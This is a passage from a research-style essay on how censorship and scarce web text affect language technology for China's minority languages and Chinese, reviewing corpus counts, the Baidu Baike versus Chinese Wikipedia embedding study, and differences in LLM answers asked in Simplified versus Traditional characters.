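These estimates are rough and compare unlike collections. MC² came from a targeted search for Chinese sites, while CulturaX kept whatever Common Crawl had fetched and the filters had let through. This probably makes the Chinese side look better than it is. Still, software errors seem to account for a large part of the Kazakh contrast and much less of the Mongolian one.

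Developers can't easily fill the Mongolian gap with Cyrillic text from across the border. No simple rule converts it into the traditional script, because the right spelling depends on context. Zhang and colleagues converted 900 MB with the only open tool they could find, then trained one model on the result and another on the same amount of authentic text. They tested both on authentic Mongolian kept out of training. As training went on, the model trained on authentic text improved steadily, while the one trained on converted text got sharply worse at predicting the test text.

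### Why there is so little text

At least four things could keep these languages out of training data: technical problems with their scripts, errors in language identification, a web that was small to begin with, and state control.

Script problems were serious in the early years, when the first Uyghur website had to use Latin letters. Crawlers still can't extract usable text from sites that store it as images or in a font with a private encoding. The Mongolian corpora may be missing a good deal of text as a result. These problems cannot explain the zeros, though, because the direct crawl found plenty of readable pages.

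Language identification explains the zeros better. FineWeb2 uses the classifier that Kargaran, Yvon and Schütze (2024) introduced in *GlotCC*. They had no reliable training text in the traditional Mongolian script and worried that the classifier would assign such pages to an unrelated language, so they generated 100,000 sentences of random letters in the script and trained the classifier to label anything similar "undetermined". This was a sensible way to keep other languages' sections clean, but a correctly crawled newspaper article in the script gets the same label as gibberish and isn't identified as Mongolian.

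Comparison with languages outside China can help show whether a small web could be enough to explain the rest. The document and character counts below are from HPLT v2. The population figures are rounded and count ethnic Uyghurs for Uyghur, ethnic Tibetans for Tibetan, ethnic Kazakhs in Kazakhstan for Kazakh, and all of the country's inhabitants for each of the other languages.

| Language and script | People | Documents | Characters | Characters per person |
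|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur, Arabic | 11.8 million | 442,400 | 1,747 million | 150 |
| Tibetan | 7.1 million | 27,440 | 269 million | 40 |
| Kazakh, Cyrillic | 14 million | 2,637,000 | 11,130 million | 800 |
| Mongolian, Cyrillic | 3.5 million | 2,121,000 | 9,327 million | 2,700 |
| Uzbek, Latin | 37 million | 706,900 | 2,846 million | 80 |
| Lao | 7.8 million | 29,500 | 85 million | 10 |
| Faroese | 55,000 | 239,900 | 582 million | 10,600 |

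The low count for Tibetan is by itself weak evidence of erasure, because a national language can also have little text. Tibetan has less than half as much text as Faroese, the language of a few rich islands in the North Atlantic. That gap could suggest suppression, but Lao, the national language of Laos, has about as many documents as Tibetan and fewer characters. Uzbek, a close relative of Uyghur, has less text per person than Uyghur does, although some Uzbek is written in Cyrillic and HPLT v2 has no category for that. Laos and Uzbekistan are not clean controls, because both have restricted what people can publish, but neither has suppressed its own national language.

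The case for state control rests on other evidence and is strongest for Uyghur, because the authorities closed named sites on known dates and imprisoned the people who ran them. For the other three languages, the corpus counts are consistent with deletion but do not prove it. The gap between Mongolian text from Mongolia and from China suggests deletion, because it remains wide in the direct crawl, which removes the labelling error. But Mongolia is an independent country that conducts its schooling, press and government in Mongolian, so it would have more text than a Chinese region even if China censored nothing.

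Language classifiers learn mainly from Wikipedia, news sites and religious texts. If a state leaves a language with few accessible sites, developers will have little material for training software to recognise it, and later crawlers may misidentify and discard the pages that survived.

### An estimate of the text lost in 2009

The three large Uyghur forums that disappeared in July 2009 had about 2.36 million posts. Nobody seems to have measured the average length of a post, so the estimate below uses three assumed lengths. It compares the resulting amounts of text with the Uyghur text that remains in MC² (736 MB, or about 394 million characters) and HPLT v2 (1,747 million characters).

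| Assumed characters per post | Estimated text lost | Compared with MC² | Compared with HPLT v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 118 million characters | 30% | 7% |
| 150 | 354 million characters | 90% | 20% |
| 300 | 708 million characters | 180% | 41% |

Fifty characters is a short remark of six or seven Uyghur words, and 300 is a full paragraph. Under the middle assumption, three websites held nearly as much Uyghur text as MC², which researchers later gathered from every good site they could find.

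The estimate is too high in some respects. Forum users quote each other and repost songs and articles, so deduplication would have removed some of the text, and no crawler would have fetched every thread. But the figures leave out hundreds of smaller sites and everything forum users would have written in the following years. The amount of text that could have reached a corpus is probably somewhere between the first two rows, plus an unknown amount from the smaller sites.

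Recovering this text would have been valuable for its informal writing, which a corpus dominated by news lacks. Uyghur still would not have become a well-supported language, since even the highest estimate of the text's size is tiny next to the 17 trillion characters of English in HPLT v2.

### Two models of Kazakh life

A corpus also reflects assumptions about where its readers live. Zhang and colleagues tested this with Kazakh, using continued pretraining (further training on raw text) to make two versions of XLM-RoBERTa-large, a multilingual model with 560 million parameters. They trained one version on 900 MB of Cyrillic Kazakh from CulturaX and the other on 900 MB of Arabic-script Kazakh from MC².

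They then wrote 25 questions on geography, politics and daily life by comparing Wikipedia articles about the two communities. Each question had one answer that fits Kazakh life in China and one that fits life in Kazakhstan. On May 1, for instance, people in China celebrate International Workers' Day, while people in Kazakhstan celebrate People's Unity Day. The answer that a model rated as more likely counted as its choice.

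The model trained on Arabic-script text chose the Chinese answer to 21 of the 25 questions (84%). The model trained on Cyrillic text chose the Kazakhstani answer to 14 (56%). On the question about local currency, the Arabic-script model clearly favoured the renminbi, while the Cyrillic model slightly favoured the Kazakhstani tenge.

Only the first result is statistically convincing. Answering by coin toss would give 14 or more out of 25 about a third of the time, but 21 or more only about once in 2,000 attempts. The Cyrillic model may therefore have had no real leaning.

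The design has other weaknesses. The team wrote the questions in English, used Google Translate to translate them into Cyrillic Kazakh, and then converted the result into Arabic script. They tested each model only in its own script and give no score for the original model without the extra text. This makes it hard to tell how much of the 84% came from the new corpus and how much from the wording of the answers. Zhang and colleagues call the study preliminary.

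If the result holds up, it matters for anyone who plans to serve Kazakhs in China with a model trained on text from Kazakhstan. The model might handle the language well but answer as if the user lived in Kazakhstan. The experiment's questions are about lakes, money and holidays. A model trained on Chinese state media could answer all of them correctly, so the experiment does not test for the effects of censorship.

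### Chinese models do no better

Chinese companies might do better with these languages because they have easier access to the people who write them. Wang, Jo and Mimno (2026), in *Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?*, compared six Chinese and four Western open models, each with between 7 and 9 billion parameters, on 21 language variants. The Chinese models included versions of Qwen, DeepSeek and Baichuan, and the Western models included Llama and Gemma.

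Their first experiment measured how efficiently a model handles the same sentence in different languages. The measure, called information parity, is

$$\mathrm{IP}(\text{text}_L)=\frac{\mathrm{NLL}(\text{text}_{\text{English}})}{\mathrm{NLL}(\text{text}_L)},$$

where NLL, the negative log-likelihood, is the model's total surprise at a text. If an English sentence costs a model 50 units of surprise and its Tibetan translation costs 200, the score for Tibetan is 0.25. A score near 1 means that the model copes with the language about as well as with English. The team averaged the scores over 997 sentences.

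The average scores of the Chinese and Western models had a correlation of 0.93 across languages. Both groups did well in French and German and badly in Uyghur and Tibetan. The Chinese models were clearly better only in Mandarin. On a reading test of 900 multiple-choice questions, the correlation was 0.99 for the models tuned to follow instructions. Most models scored close to 25% on the Tibetan questions, which is the score expected from guessing.

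In a third experiment, Wang and colleagues asked the models to name the language of 101 texts from MC², accepting any reply that contained the right name. Most models recognised at least three quarters of the Tibetan and Mongolian texts, but most failed on Uyghur, and all did badly on Kazakh. Tibetan and traditional Mongolian have distinctive scripts, so a model can probably name them without being able to read them. Uyghur and Kazakh both use Arabic letters, which had also misled the classifier behind CulturaX. The only model good at Uyghur was a version of Llama 3, which is American, and the worst in all four languages was the Chinese model Baichuan2.

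Wang and colleagues attribute the similarity to benchmarks, the public tests developers compete on. DeepSeek reported results for R1 on ten English benchmarks and three Chinese ones. The Qwen team tested its model in Arabic, Japanese, Korean and Turkish, but in none of China's minority languages. Shared training data would also make the models similar. The developers of Yi, another Chinese model, took 80% of their data from Common Crawl.

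This explanation is about developers' priorities, not censorship. It fits the results well, including the models' poor performance in Lao and Burmese, which are national languages outside China. But the experiments could not have detected erasure. If Chinese and Western developers both train on a web that has lost its Uyghur forums, their models will all be weak in Uyghur, and their results will correlate strongly whatever caused the shortage. Benchmarks can explain why no company made a special effort to find more text, but erasure affects how much text there was to find.

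The high correlation is also weak evidence about small differences between minority languages, because it mostly reflects the huge gap between languages such as French and Tibetan. All ten models are small and date from 2025 or earlier. Today's largest models may well do better, but they probably still perform poorly. *Diversity in Unity, Theory in Practice*, which introduced a benchmark for China's minority languages in November 2026, still attributes models' limited performance in languages with little data to that scarcity and to the digital divide. About 32% of the benchmark's material comes from sources centred on minorities' own knowledge. Earlier tests mostly checked basic language skills or reused existing datasets, so a model could pass them without knowing much about the people who speak the language.

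### Where new text will come from

Future corpora depend on people continuing to write in these languages. China's law on promoting ethnic unity and progress, in force since July 2026, makes them less likely to do so. As Wang and colleagues summarise it, the law promotes Mandarin as the language of education and government. Where Mandarin appears next to a minority language in public, the Mandarin must be more prominent.

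These provisions would change training data slowly, without deleting any web pages. A child who does all her schooling in Mandarin may speak Uyghur or Mongolian at home but never learn to write an essay in it. Fewer official documents in minority languages would also mean less of the formal text that now fills the corpora. The law is too recent for anyone to have measured such effects. Mandarin was already favoured before the law, a policy that Wang and colleagues trace to a constitutional amendment of 1982.

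The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank in Canberra, reported in December 2025 that China was building language models to monitor communication in minority languages. Until now, posts in Tibetan or Uyghur have been harder to police automatically than posts in Chinese, for the same reason that chatbots handle Tibetan and Uyghur badly. Better models would remove that protection. They could help censors take down a post within minutes, before any crawler reached it, and people who expected this might not write it at all.

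Building such models requires text, which gives the state a reason to collect what the public corpora lack. Large private collections already exist. CINO, a Chinese model for minority languages released in 2022, was trained on an unpublished corpus that is three times the size of MC² but covers additional languages. Outside researchers cannot check how much Uyghur or Tibetan it contains, or whether any of its text came from sites that have since disappeared.

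## Word meanings learned from Baidu Baike and from Chinese Wikipedia

Chinese, unlike Uyghur or Tibetan, has more than enough text to train a model, but censorship can still change what the model learns by affecting what people write and how they write it. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) seems to be the first direct test of this effect on language technology. It compares what software learned from Baidu Baike, a censored online encyclopedia, with what it learned from Chinese Wikipedia, which the authorities block but cannot rewrite. The tests covered political concepts, events and figures, not ethnic minorities.

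The study used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in a corpus. Large language models have since replaced them. These embeddings give a word the same numbers in every sentence, while a language model adjusts its representation to the context, so the study's figures do not carry over to today's chatbots. The older technique does have an advantage for studying censorship, because embeddings are not tuned to answer users and so refusals cannot hide what they learned from the text.

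### How the two encyclopedias grew apart

Chinese Wikipedia opened in 2001. Between 2004 and 2008, the authorities occasionally blocked all of it for a few days to a few months. Associated Press' *Baidu debuts online encyclopedia*, from May 2006, says one such block was apparently due to concern about the site's content on Tibet, Taiwan and other topics. After 2008, the censors mostly blocked single pages, such as those on the Tiananmen protests of 1989. This became impossible as Wikipedia moved to encrypted connections, which prevent censors from seeing which page a reader opens. On May 19, 2015, China blocked the whole Chinese edition, and in 2019 it extended the block to all other languages.

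Chinese Wikipedia lost about 3 million page views a day because of the 2015 block, according to an estimate cited by Yang and Roberts. An earlier block, in 2005, also reduced how much people wrote. In *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute*, Zhang and Zhu (2011) found that contributors who could still reach the site cut their contributions by 42.8% on average. They argue that people write partly for an audience, and they found that the contributors who cared most about the social side of editing cut back the most. A block can therefore reduce the text that a crawler finds outside China without deleting anything.

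Baidu, the company behind China's main search engine, launched Baike in April 2006 and warned that it would delete attacks on the government. In 2013 Baike had more than 5 million entries, about seven times as many as Chinese Wikipedia's roughly 700,000, according to *Who’s the Boss* (2013), a comparison by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. The South China Morning Post's *How Baidu built an encyclopedia with 16 times more Chinese entries* reported that Baike had over 16 million entries by October 2019, 16 times as many as Wikipedia.

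Citizen Lab thought that Baidu's dominance in search might matter more than the block, since Baike entries appear at or near the top of its results. Baidu also rewards its volunteers. The South China Morning Post profiled a graphic designer from Inner Mongolia who had edited more than 30,000 entries, many about Korean pop stars, and could exchange her points for prizes such as an iPhone.

Baidu reviews every edit to Baike before publishing it and requires editors to register under their real names, whereas Wikipedia publishes edits immediately and lets people write anonymously. For Baike entries on national leaders, other political figures, political information and the military, editors may cite only government outlets such as the Xinhua news agency and the *People's Daily*. These rules probably also deter people from attempting certain entries.

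### Missing entries and locked ones

Baike had no page for the June 4 Incident of 1989, the legal activist Chen Guangcheng, or Democracy Wall, where people in Beijing put up political posters in the late 1970s. It also had none for Wu'erkaixi, a Uyghur and one of the student leaders of 1989. When Yang and Roberts tried to create entries titled "June Fourth Movement" and "Wu'erkaixi", the site automatically returned an error. The error is better evidence of censorship than a missing page, which might only mean that nobody had tried to write one.

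Jason Ng, a researcher at Citizen Lab, identified subjects missing from Baike by searching for 5,143 keywords in Wikipedia, Baike and Hudong, a rival Chinese encyclopedia. His script found no Baike entry for the Xinjiang independence movement, the Tibetan Youth Congress or Lobsang Sangay, who then led the Tibetan government in exile. Ng warned that his simple matching would produce false positives, and it evidently did, since his results also listed August, escalators and the Manchu, one of China's largest minorities, as missing from Baike.

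Ng also listed existing entries that ordinary users could not edit. On Baike these included Tibet, the Dalai Lama, the exiled Uyghur leader Rebiya Kadeer and the Tibetan writer Woeser. They also included diabetes and the giant salamander, so a lock alone does not show political control. Wikipedia had also locked its page on the Dalai Lama, but it publishes a list of its locked pages and Baike apparently does not.

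A missing entry is more likely to leave a gap in a model's knowledge, while a locked entry, which few people can correct, is more likely to produce a slant. Article length also matters. Baike's article on the dissident artist Ai Weiwei had about 2,000 characters, while Wikipedia's had more than 20,000, even though the median Baike article in Ng's sample was about twice as long as the median Wikipedia article.

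### Measuring the company a word keeps

Yang and Roberts used embeddings that other researchers had trained on each encyclopedia with the same algorithm, Word2Vec. These embeddings represent each word as a vector of 300 numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts get vectors that point in similar directions. Yang and Roberts added a third embedding, trained on *People's Daily* articles from 1947 to 2016, as a benchmark for official language.

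Their test adapts a method that researchers had developed to find racial and gender stereotypes in embeddings. It compares target words, such as "democracy", with positive and negative attribute words, such as "stability" and "chaos". The measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

$$\cos(\vec t,\vec p)=\frac{\vec t\cdot\vec p}{|\vec t|\,|\vec p|}.$$

The cosine similarity of two word vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In a simple example, "stability" is (1, 0) and "chaos" is (0, 1). If one corpus puts "democracy" at (4, 3), its similarity is 0.8 to "stability" and 0.6 to "chaos", a difference of +0.2. If another corpus puts it at (3, 4), the difference is −0.2, so "democracy" has more negative associations there.

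With many attribute words, the score of a target word $t$ is its average similarity to the positive words $A$ minus its average similarity to the negative words $B$:

$$\text{score}(t)=\frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{a\in A}\cos(\vec t,\vec a)-\frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{b\in B}\cos(\vec t,\vec b),$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of positive and negative words.

The effect size for a category is its average score in Baike minus its average score in Wikipedia, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. In the example, the averages differ by −0.4, so a standard deviation of 0.5 would give an effect size of −0.8. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. To see whether chance could explain a difference, Yang and Roberts randomly reassigned the words' scores to the two corpora and checked how often this gave a larger difference in the expected direction.

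Before comparing the embeddings, Yang and Roberts standardized each one by subtracting each dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Without this step, a shift shared by all the word vectors in an embedding could distort their cosine similarities. For example, if every vector shifted by 10 in both dimensions, (1, 0) and (0, 1) would become (11, 10) and (10, 11). Their cosine would rise from 0 to 0.995, although the distance between them would stay the same.

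The team chose the target words partly by machine, to limit its own influence. For most categories, three native speakers agreed on one central word, such as "election". The team then took the 50 words nearest to it in each of the two embeddings, and the speakers kept those that fitted the category. They rejected "Japanese Diet", for instance, as too specific to one country. For events and for people whom the Communist Party denounces, the team used names instead.

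One set of attribute words had 16 words for stability and prosperity and 16 for disorder and decline, because party propaganda links China's system with the former and Western democracy with the latter. The other set came from a general dictionary of positive and negative Chinese words.

### Results by category

A negative number in this table means that a category has more negative associations in Baike, or the *People's Daily*, than in Wikipedia. The figures in brackets are the probabilities from the random reassignment.

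| Category | Baike, stability words | Baike, general words | *People's Daily*, stability words | *People's Daily*, general words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62 (0.01) | 0.06 (0.60) | −0.29 | −0.51 |
| Democracy | −0.50 (0.05) | −0.56 (0.03) | −0.40 | −0.97 |
| Election | −0.27 (0.13) | −0.33 (0.05) | −0.43 | −0.91 |
| Collective action | −0.66 (<0.01) | −0.09 (0.34) | −0.81 | −0.10 |
| Figures the party denounces | −0.91 (<0.01) | 0.50 (0.99) | 0.44 | −0.06 |
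| Social control | 0.70 (0.04) | 0.68 (0.01) | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Surveillance | 0.09 (0.32) | 0.73 (<0.01) | 0.31 | 0.84 |
| Communist Party | 1.05 (0.02) | 1.39 (<0.01) | 1.39 | 1.22 |
| Historical events | 0.14 (0.19) | 0.27 (0.01) | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Figures the party extols | 0.59 (<0.01) | 1.17 (<0.01) | 1.51 | 1.29 |

Yang and Roberts expected negative numbers in the first five rows and positive numbers in the others. Of the 20 comparisons between Baike and Wikipedia, 14 were in the expected direction with a p-value of 0.05 or less. Chance alone would produce about one. The largest differences concern the party and its leaders.

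Yang and Roberts call the pattern consistent across both sets of attribute words, which overstates the result for two categories. In Baike, words for freedom and collective action are closer to words for disorder than they are in Wikipedia, but hardly closer to negative words in general. A model trained on Baike might therefore associate protest with instability but not with immorality. The result for historical events may be weak because the list includes both the Long March, which the party celebrates, and June Fourth, which it hides.

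The oddest result was for the denounced figures, whose names are closer in Baike than in Wikipedia both to words for decline and disorder and to positive words in general. Yang and Roberts suspect that Baike has too little text about these people to give their names a stable meaning. Of 18 such figures, two thirds had more pages linking to them in Wikipedia than in Baike, though Wikipedia is much smaller. If too little text is the cause, partial erasure can weaken the signal the test is meant to detect.

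The differences also partly reflect who writes each encyclopedia, not only Baidu's review. People in Taiwan, Hong Kong and the diaspora write much of Chinese Wikipedia, and they would describe elections differently from mainland editors even if nobody censored either group. Yang and Roberts acknowledge that they cannot isolate the effect of censorship, and they treat Wikipedia as the closest available approximation to an uncensored Baike. The two groups of editors probably differ more now. In 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, banned seven mainland users from all its sites and revoked the administrative rights of 12 other people.

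### Words that drop out of the test

An embedding has no vector for a word missing from its corpus, so the test could use only words found in both vocabularies. Yang and Roberts had to drop six target words from the comparison of Baike and Wikipedia and five from the comparison with the *People's Daily*.

Discarding six of more than 180 words hardly matters for concepts such as democracy, but the same rule could invalidate a test for an erased group. If a test used the names of ten Uyghur writers, and Baike never mentioned seven of them but described the other three just as Wikipedia does, the test would discard the seven and show no difference between the encyclopedias. If Baike instead mentioned all ten with hostility, the test would show a strong effect. The method can detect slant but not complete absence, so it would miss the most thorough erasure. In such a case, a list of the discarded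 words would be more informative than the effect size.

### From word meanings to judgments about headlines

Yang and Roberts then tested whether the differences affected a practical task, classifying news headlines as positive or negative. They had people label 5,000 headlines drawn at random from a standard Chinese dataset. For the test, they collected 12,669 other headlines from Google News in July and August 2020, each containing one of 182 target words, and had them labelled in the same way. The main analysis left out neutral headlines.

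Three kinds of classifier, Naive Bayes, a support vector machine and a small neural network called TextCNN, learned from the same labelled headlines. Each kind had one version that took its word meanings from Baidu Baike and another that took them from Chinese Wikipedia. Accuracy was almost the same with either encyclopedia. TextCNN, the most accurate of the three, scored 82.8% with Baike and 81.6% with Wikipedia, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have chosen Baike.

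However, the two versions tended to err in different directions. The numbers below are estimates of how much more positively the Baike version labelled headlines than the Wikipedia version did, after allowing for differences between target words.

| Headlines about | Naive Bayes | Support vector machine | TextCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.13 | −0.06 | −0.04 |
| Democracy | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.04 |
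| Election | −0.11 | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| Collective action | −0.13 | −0.07 | −0.05 |
| Figures the party extols | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

For social control, surveillance, the Communist Party and historical events, there was mostly no clear difference. One headline read "Tsai Ing-wen: Hope Hong Kong Can Enjoy Democracy as Taiwan Does", quoting Taiwan's president at the time. People and the Wikipedia version of Naive Bayes labelled it positive, but the Baike version labelled it negative. For a headline about whether freedom was to blame for cancel culture, only the Baike version matched people's label.

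TextCNN, the most accurate classifier, showed the smallest differences for the four democratic categories. When Yang and Roberts put the neutral headlines back in, it no longer showed a statistically clear difference in any of the four, though it still favoured the party's leaders. The slant in the word meanings is therefore better established than its effect on an accurate classifier.

### Uyghurs and Tibetans in the two encyclopedias

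Four of the target words concern Tibet, and none concerns Uyghurs. Two of the four are names for the Dalai Lama, and the other two are official terms for historical events, the "peaceful liberation" of Tibet and the emancipation of its serfs. Yang and Roberts report only category averages, so their results do not show how Baike treats these four words.

No later study seems to have compared how the two encyclopedias describe Uyghurs or Tibetans, and the existing evidence is scattered. The blog post *Baidu Encyclopedia First* (2015) noted that Baike's entry on the photographer Qurbanjan Semet gave his name in Uyghur script, whereas Chinese sources had usually given only a Chinese version of such names. Baike listed the Uyghur spelling under "foreign names", but including it could still help a model connect Chinese and Uyghur texts about him.

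A study of minorities cannot assume that Wikipedia is neutral either. In *“民族冲突”与“恐怖袭击”* ("Ethnic Conflict" and "Terrorist Attack"), Gan, Guan and Fei (2019) compared English Wikipedia's articles on the 2014 knife attack at Kunming railway station, which the Chinese authorities blamed on Xinjiang separatists, and the 2017 knife attack at London Bridge. They argue that Wikipedia presented Kunming as ethnic conflict and London as terrorism. Reactions and commentary made up 51% of the Kunming article and 17% of the London one.

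Some of their evidence is poor. They misread a sentence saying there was little evidence that the attackers were Uyghurs as conceding that such evidence existed, and their own table shows that the Kunming article did use the word "terrorist". The difference in space is harder to dismiss, although it may exist partly because there was little independent reporting from Kunming to cite. They did not examine Baike or Chinese Wikipedia.

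Liu, Bono and Pierri (2024) applied word-association testing to language models in *Comparing diversity, negativity, and stereotypes in Chinese-language AI technologies*. They prompted Baidu's search engine and two Chinese models, Ernie and Qwen, for words describing 240 social groups in China. Across more than 30,000 responses, the models expressed a wider range of views than the search engine, and Baidu and Qwen produced negative words more often than Ernie. This method can compare finished products, but it cannot trace a word to the text behind it, because companies tune and filter their products' output. The two encyclopedias remain useful for tracing words to their source text, and other researchers have since trained a classifier on them.

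In January 2026 Baidu launched an international edition of Baike, with AI-assisted translations of its articles into English, French, Spanish, Russian and Japanese. If crawlers collect these pages, text that passed Baidu's review will enter corpora in languages where Chinese censors have had much less influence.

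## One question asked in Simplified and in Traditional Chinese

ChatGPT once gave very different answers to "Tell me about the Uyghur people" when asked in Simplified characters, the standard script of mainland China, and in Traditional characters, the standard script of Taiwan and Hong Kong. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) includes both answers in English translation. The comparison below paraphrases them.

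| | Asked in Simplified characters | Asked in Traditional characters |
|---|---|---|
| Who the Uyghurs are | A minority in northwest China, mostly in Xinjiang, and one of the country's largest Muslim minorities | A Muslim ethnic group in Xinjiang |
| Culture | Farming and herding, music, dance, handicrafts and two named festivals | Unique traditions in culture, religion and language |
| Treatment by the government | Nothing | Discrimination, heavy surveillance and genocide, with large camps that force people to give up their religion, learn Chinese and accept the party's ideology |
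| Conflict | Some recent tension with Han people, for social, religious and political reasons | Strong international condemnation of the Chinese government |

The same model wrote both answers, so it had learned about the camps, and the Simplified answer is not evidence of a gap in its knowledge. If such differences are regular, the model's answers are slanted depending on the script of the question, and a user who writes in only one script would never notice.

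A single pair of answers can't establish that. Ahmed and Knockel, two of the 2025 study's three authors, had already published this pair a year earlier, among some exploratory tests in *The Impact of Online Censorship on LLMs* (2024). That paper identifies the model as GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is not one of the seven models in the 2025 study. The 2025 study covers censored subjects in general and gives no separate figures for Uyghurs or any other minority.

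### Two scripts for one language

Comparing answers in Chinese and English is difficult because translation may slightly change a question's meaning. Comparing Simplified and Traditional Chinese avoids most of this problem because the words and grammar can stay the same. A model can still tell the scripts apart, since many characters have a different computer code in each. Most Simplified text comes from mainland China, where censorship is strict, while writers in Taiwan and Hong Kong, who mostly use Traditional characters, have had more freedom. If sanitized content shapes a model's answers, the effect should be stronger in Simplified characters.

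The people who use the two scripts differ in vocabulary as well as in exposure to censorship. A computer mouse, for example, is *shubiao* on the mainland and *huashu* in Taiwan. In *Characterizing Bias*, Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models definitions of 110 things that have different names in the two places. When the question was in Traditional characters, the models repeatedly used the mainland word for about 38 of the 110 on average. When it was in Simplified characters, they repeatedly used the Taiwanese word for only about four. If mainland text influences Traditional answers in the same way on political subjects, comparing the scripts will understate its influence.

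Lyu and colleagues also asked the models to choose an employee from a list of ten mainland and ten Taiwanese names. Most models chose Taiwanese names more often, partly because they tended to choose names containing particular characters. So a model's output can favour one side of the Taiwan Strait for reasons unrelated to censorship.

Each script is also used in more than one place. Singapore and Malaysia use Simplified characters, and Chinese speakers abroad use both. *RegioZH* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 2,607 questions about local expressions. The models' average accuracy was 58% for mainland expressions but 32% for Singaporean ones, and 61% for Taiwanese expressions but 39% for Hong Kong ones. Humans scored between 78% and 86% for every region. Converting the questions from one script to the other made little difference to accuracy, which suggests that script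 alone has little effect on how well a model understands ordinary Chinese.

Political opinion is harder to separate from censorship, as it was in the comparison of Baidu Baike with Chinese Wikipedia.

### The questions and the models

Ahmed and colleagues put every request in the form "Tell me about" followed by a subject, because they wanted to see what a model volunteers. The subjects came from four lists:

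- 582 terms known to trigger censorship on Chinese platforms. They comprise 206 that the party dislikes, such as "Tibetan independence", 130 that it wants to protect from criticism, such as "Xi Jinping", 149 sexual terms and 97 others.
- 500 political prisoners, drawn at random from the database of the Congressional-Executive Commission on China.
- 65 subjects the team chose itself, on politics, religion and the United States.
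- 491 ordinary nouns as a control. The team drew 500 at random from an English dictionary database and removed those that might be sensitive.

The researchers used Google Translate for the two Chinese versions. They sent each request to each model ten times because a model's answers vary between attempts. The seven models were GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Flash and 1.5 Pro from Google, Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, and Llama 3.2 from Meta. The researchers left out Chinese models, whose developers have to build in censorship that would hide any effect of the training text.

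The team also made every request in English, with instructions to answer in either Simplified or Traditional Chinese. This was meant to separate the effect of the question's language from that of the answer's. In all, the team collected about 459,000 answers between November 2024 and January 2025.

### Four ways to look for censorship

The team first counted refusals, using a program that searched for phrases such as "I cannot" and "I'm sorry". The team then removed these answers and converted the remaining Traditional ones to Simplified, so that the difference in script would not affect the other three measures.

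A sentiment model then scored how positive, negative and neutral each answer was. Ahmed and colleagues added the positive and negative scores to measure opinion. They expected less opinion in the answers in Simplified Chinese because censorship discourages people from expressing it.

The third measure was CensorshipDetector, a classifier the team built for the study. The team trained it on 587,819 articles in Baidu Baike, where Baidu reviews every edit before publication, and on Chinese Wikipedia. It scores any Chinese text from 0 (similar to Wikipedia) to 1 (similar to Baike). The team counted an answer as "censored" if it scored above 0.5.

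To check that the classifier worked on other kinds of text, they tested it on news. It labelled 2,803 of 3,007 articles from Chinese state media as censored and 1,769 of 2,032 from the Chinese edition of the *New York Times* as uncensored, an overall accuracy of 91%.

For the fourth measure, Ahmed and colleagues trained word embeddings on the answers and calculated how close each subject was to 70 positive and 70 negative adjectives. They added the positive and negative associations, as they had done with sentiment, whereas Yang and Roberts had subtracted the negative from the positive to see which way a corpus leaned. The sentiment and embedding measures therefore show how opinionated the answers are, but not whether they are positive or negative.

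This is a weakness, because propaganda can be very opinionated. In another printed example, ChatGPT's answer in Simplified Chinese about the Communist Party praises it for seeking the people's happiness. Under the added scores, such praise would count as a sign of free expression.

### Results by model

The team ran eight tests on each model, one for each combination of four measures and two request languages, for 56 in all. For the sensitive subjects, 32 of the 56 tests met the team's standard for evidence of censorship bias, including at least three for every model. Chance alone would produce about three such results across all 56.

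The same tests on the ordinary nouns gave 21 significant results, also far more than expected by chance, so models answer differently in the two scripts even on uncensored subjects. The sensitive subjects gave 32 significant results. That difference is modest, especially since the noun list is less than half as long and so less likely to reveal small effects, though Ahmed and colleagues describe the evidence for the sensitive subjects as far greater.

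The next table covers the requests made in Chinese. "Yes" means a significant difference in the direction the team expected, and "nouns too" means the ordinary nouns also produced a significant difference.

| Model | Refusals | Less opinion in Simplified (sentiment) | More "censored" answers in Simplified | Less opinion in Simplified (embeddings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | More in Simplified | Yes, nouns too | Yes | Yes |
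| GPT-4o mini | More in Traditional | Yes | No | No |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | More in Traditional | Yes, nouns too | Yes | No |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | More in Simplified | No | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.2 | No clear difference | No | Yes, nouns too | No |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | More in Traditional | Yes | No | Yes, nouns too |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | More in Traditional, nouns too | No | No | Yes, nouns too |

Excluding refusals, 11 of these 21 tests were positive, and six of the 11 had no counterpart among the nouns. The evidence is strongest for GPT-4o, which had two of the six, while Llama 3.2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had none.

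Some average scores do differ along political lines. Except for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all the models wrote more positively in Simplified than in Traditional about subjects the party protects, and these six models were more positive about the political prisoners in Traditional. This pattern suggests a slant more than the general opinion scores do, because it concerns which people and institutions a model favours.

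Requests in English gave 15 positive results out of 28, and requests in Chinese gave 17. Eight of the 15 had no counterpart among the nouns. The script of the answer therefore seems to matter even when the question is in English, so users cannot rely on asking in English to remove the difference.

Ahmed and colleagues advise users to prefer smaller models and suggest that Anthropic's were the least affected. Their counts hardly support either claim. GPT-4o had one more positive result than its smaller version, but Gemini 1.5 Pro had one fewer than the smaller Flash. Llama had the fewest positive results.

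### Comparing the control list properly

The study tests the sensitive subjects and the nouns separately. A result that is significant for one list and not for the other may still reflect nearly equal differences, particularly when one list is much shorter. A better test would ask whether the difference between scripts is larger for sensitive subjects than for nouns:

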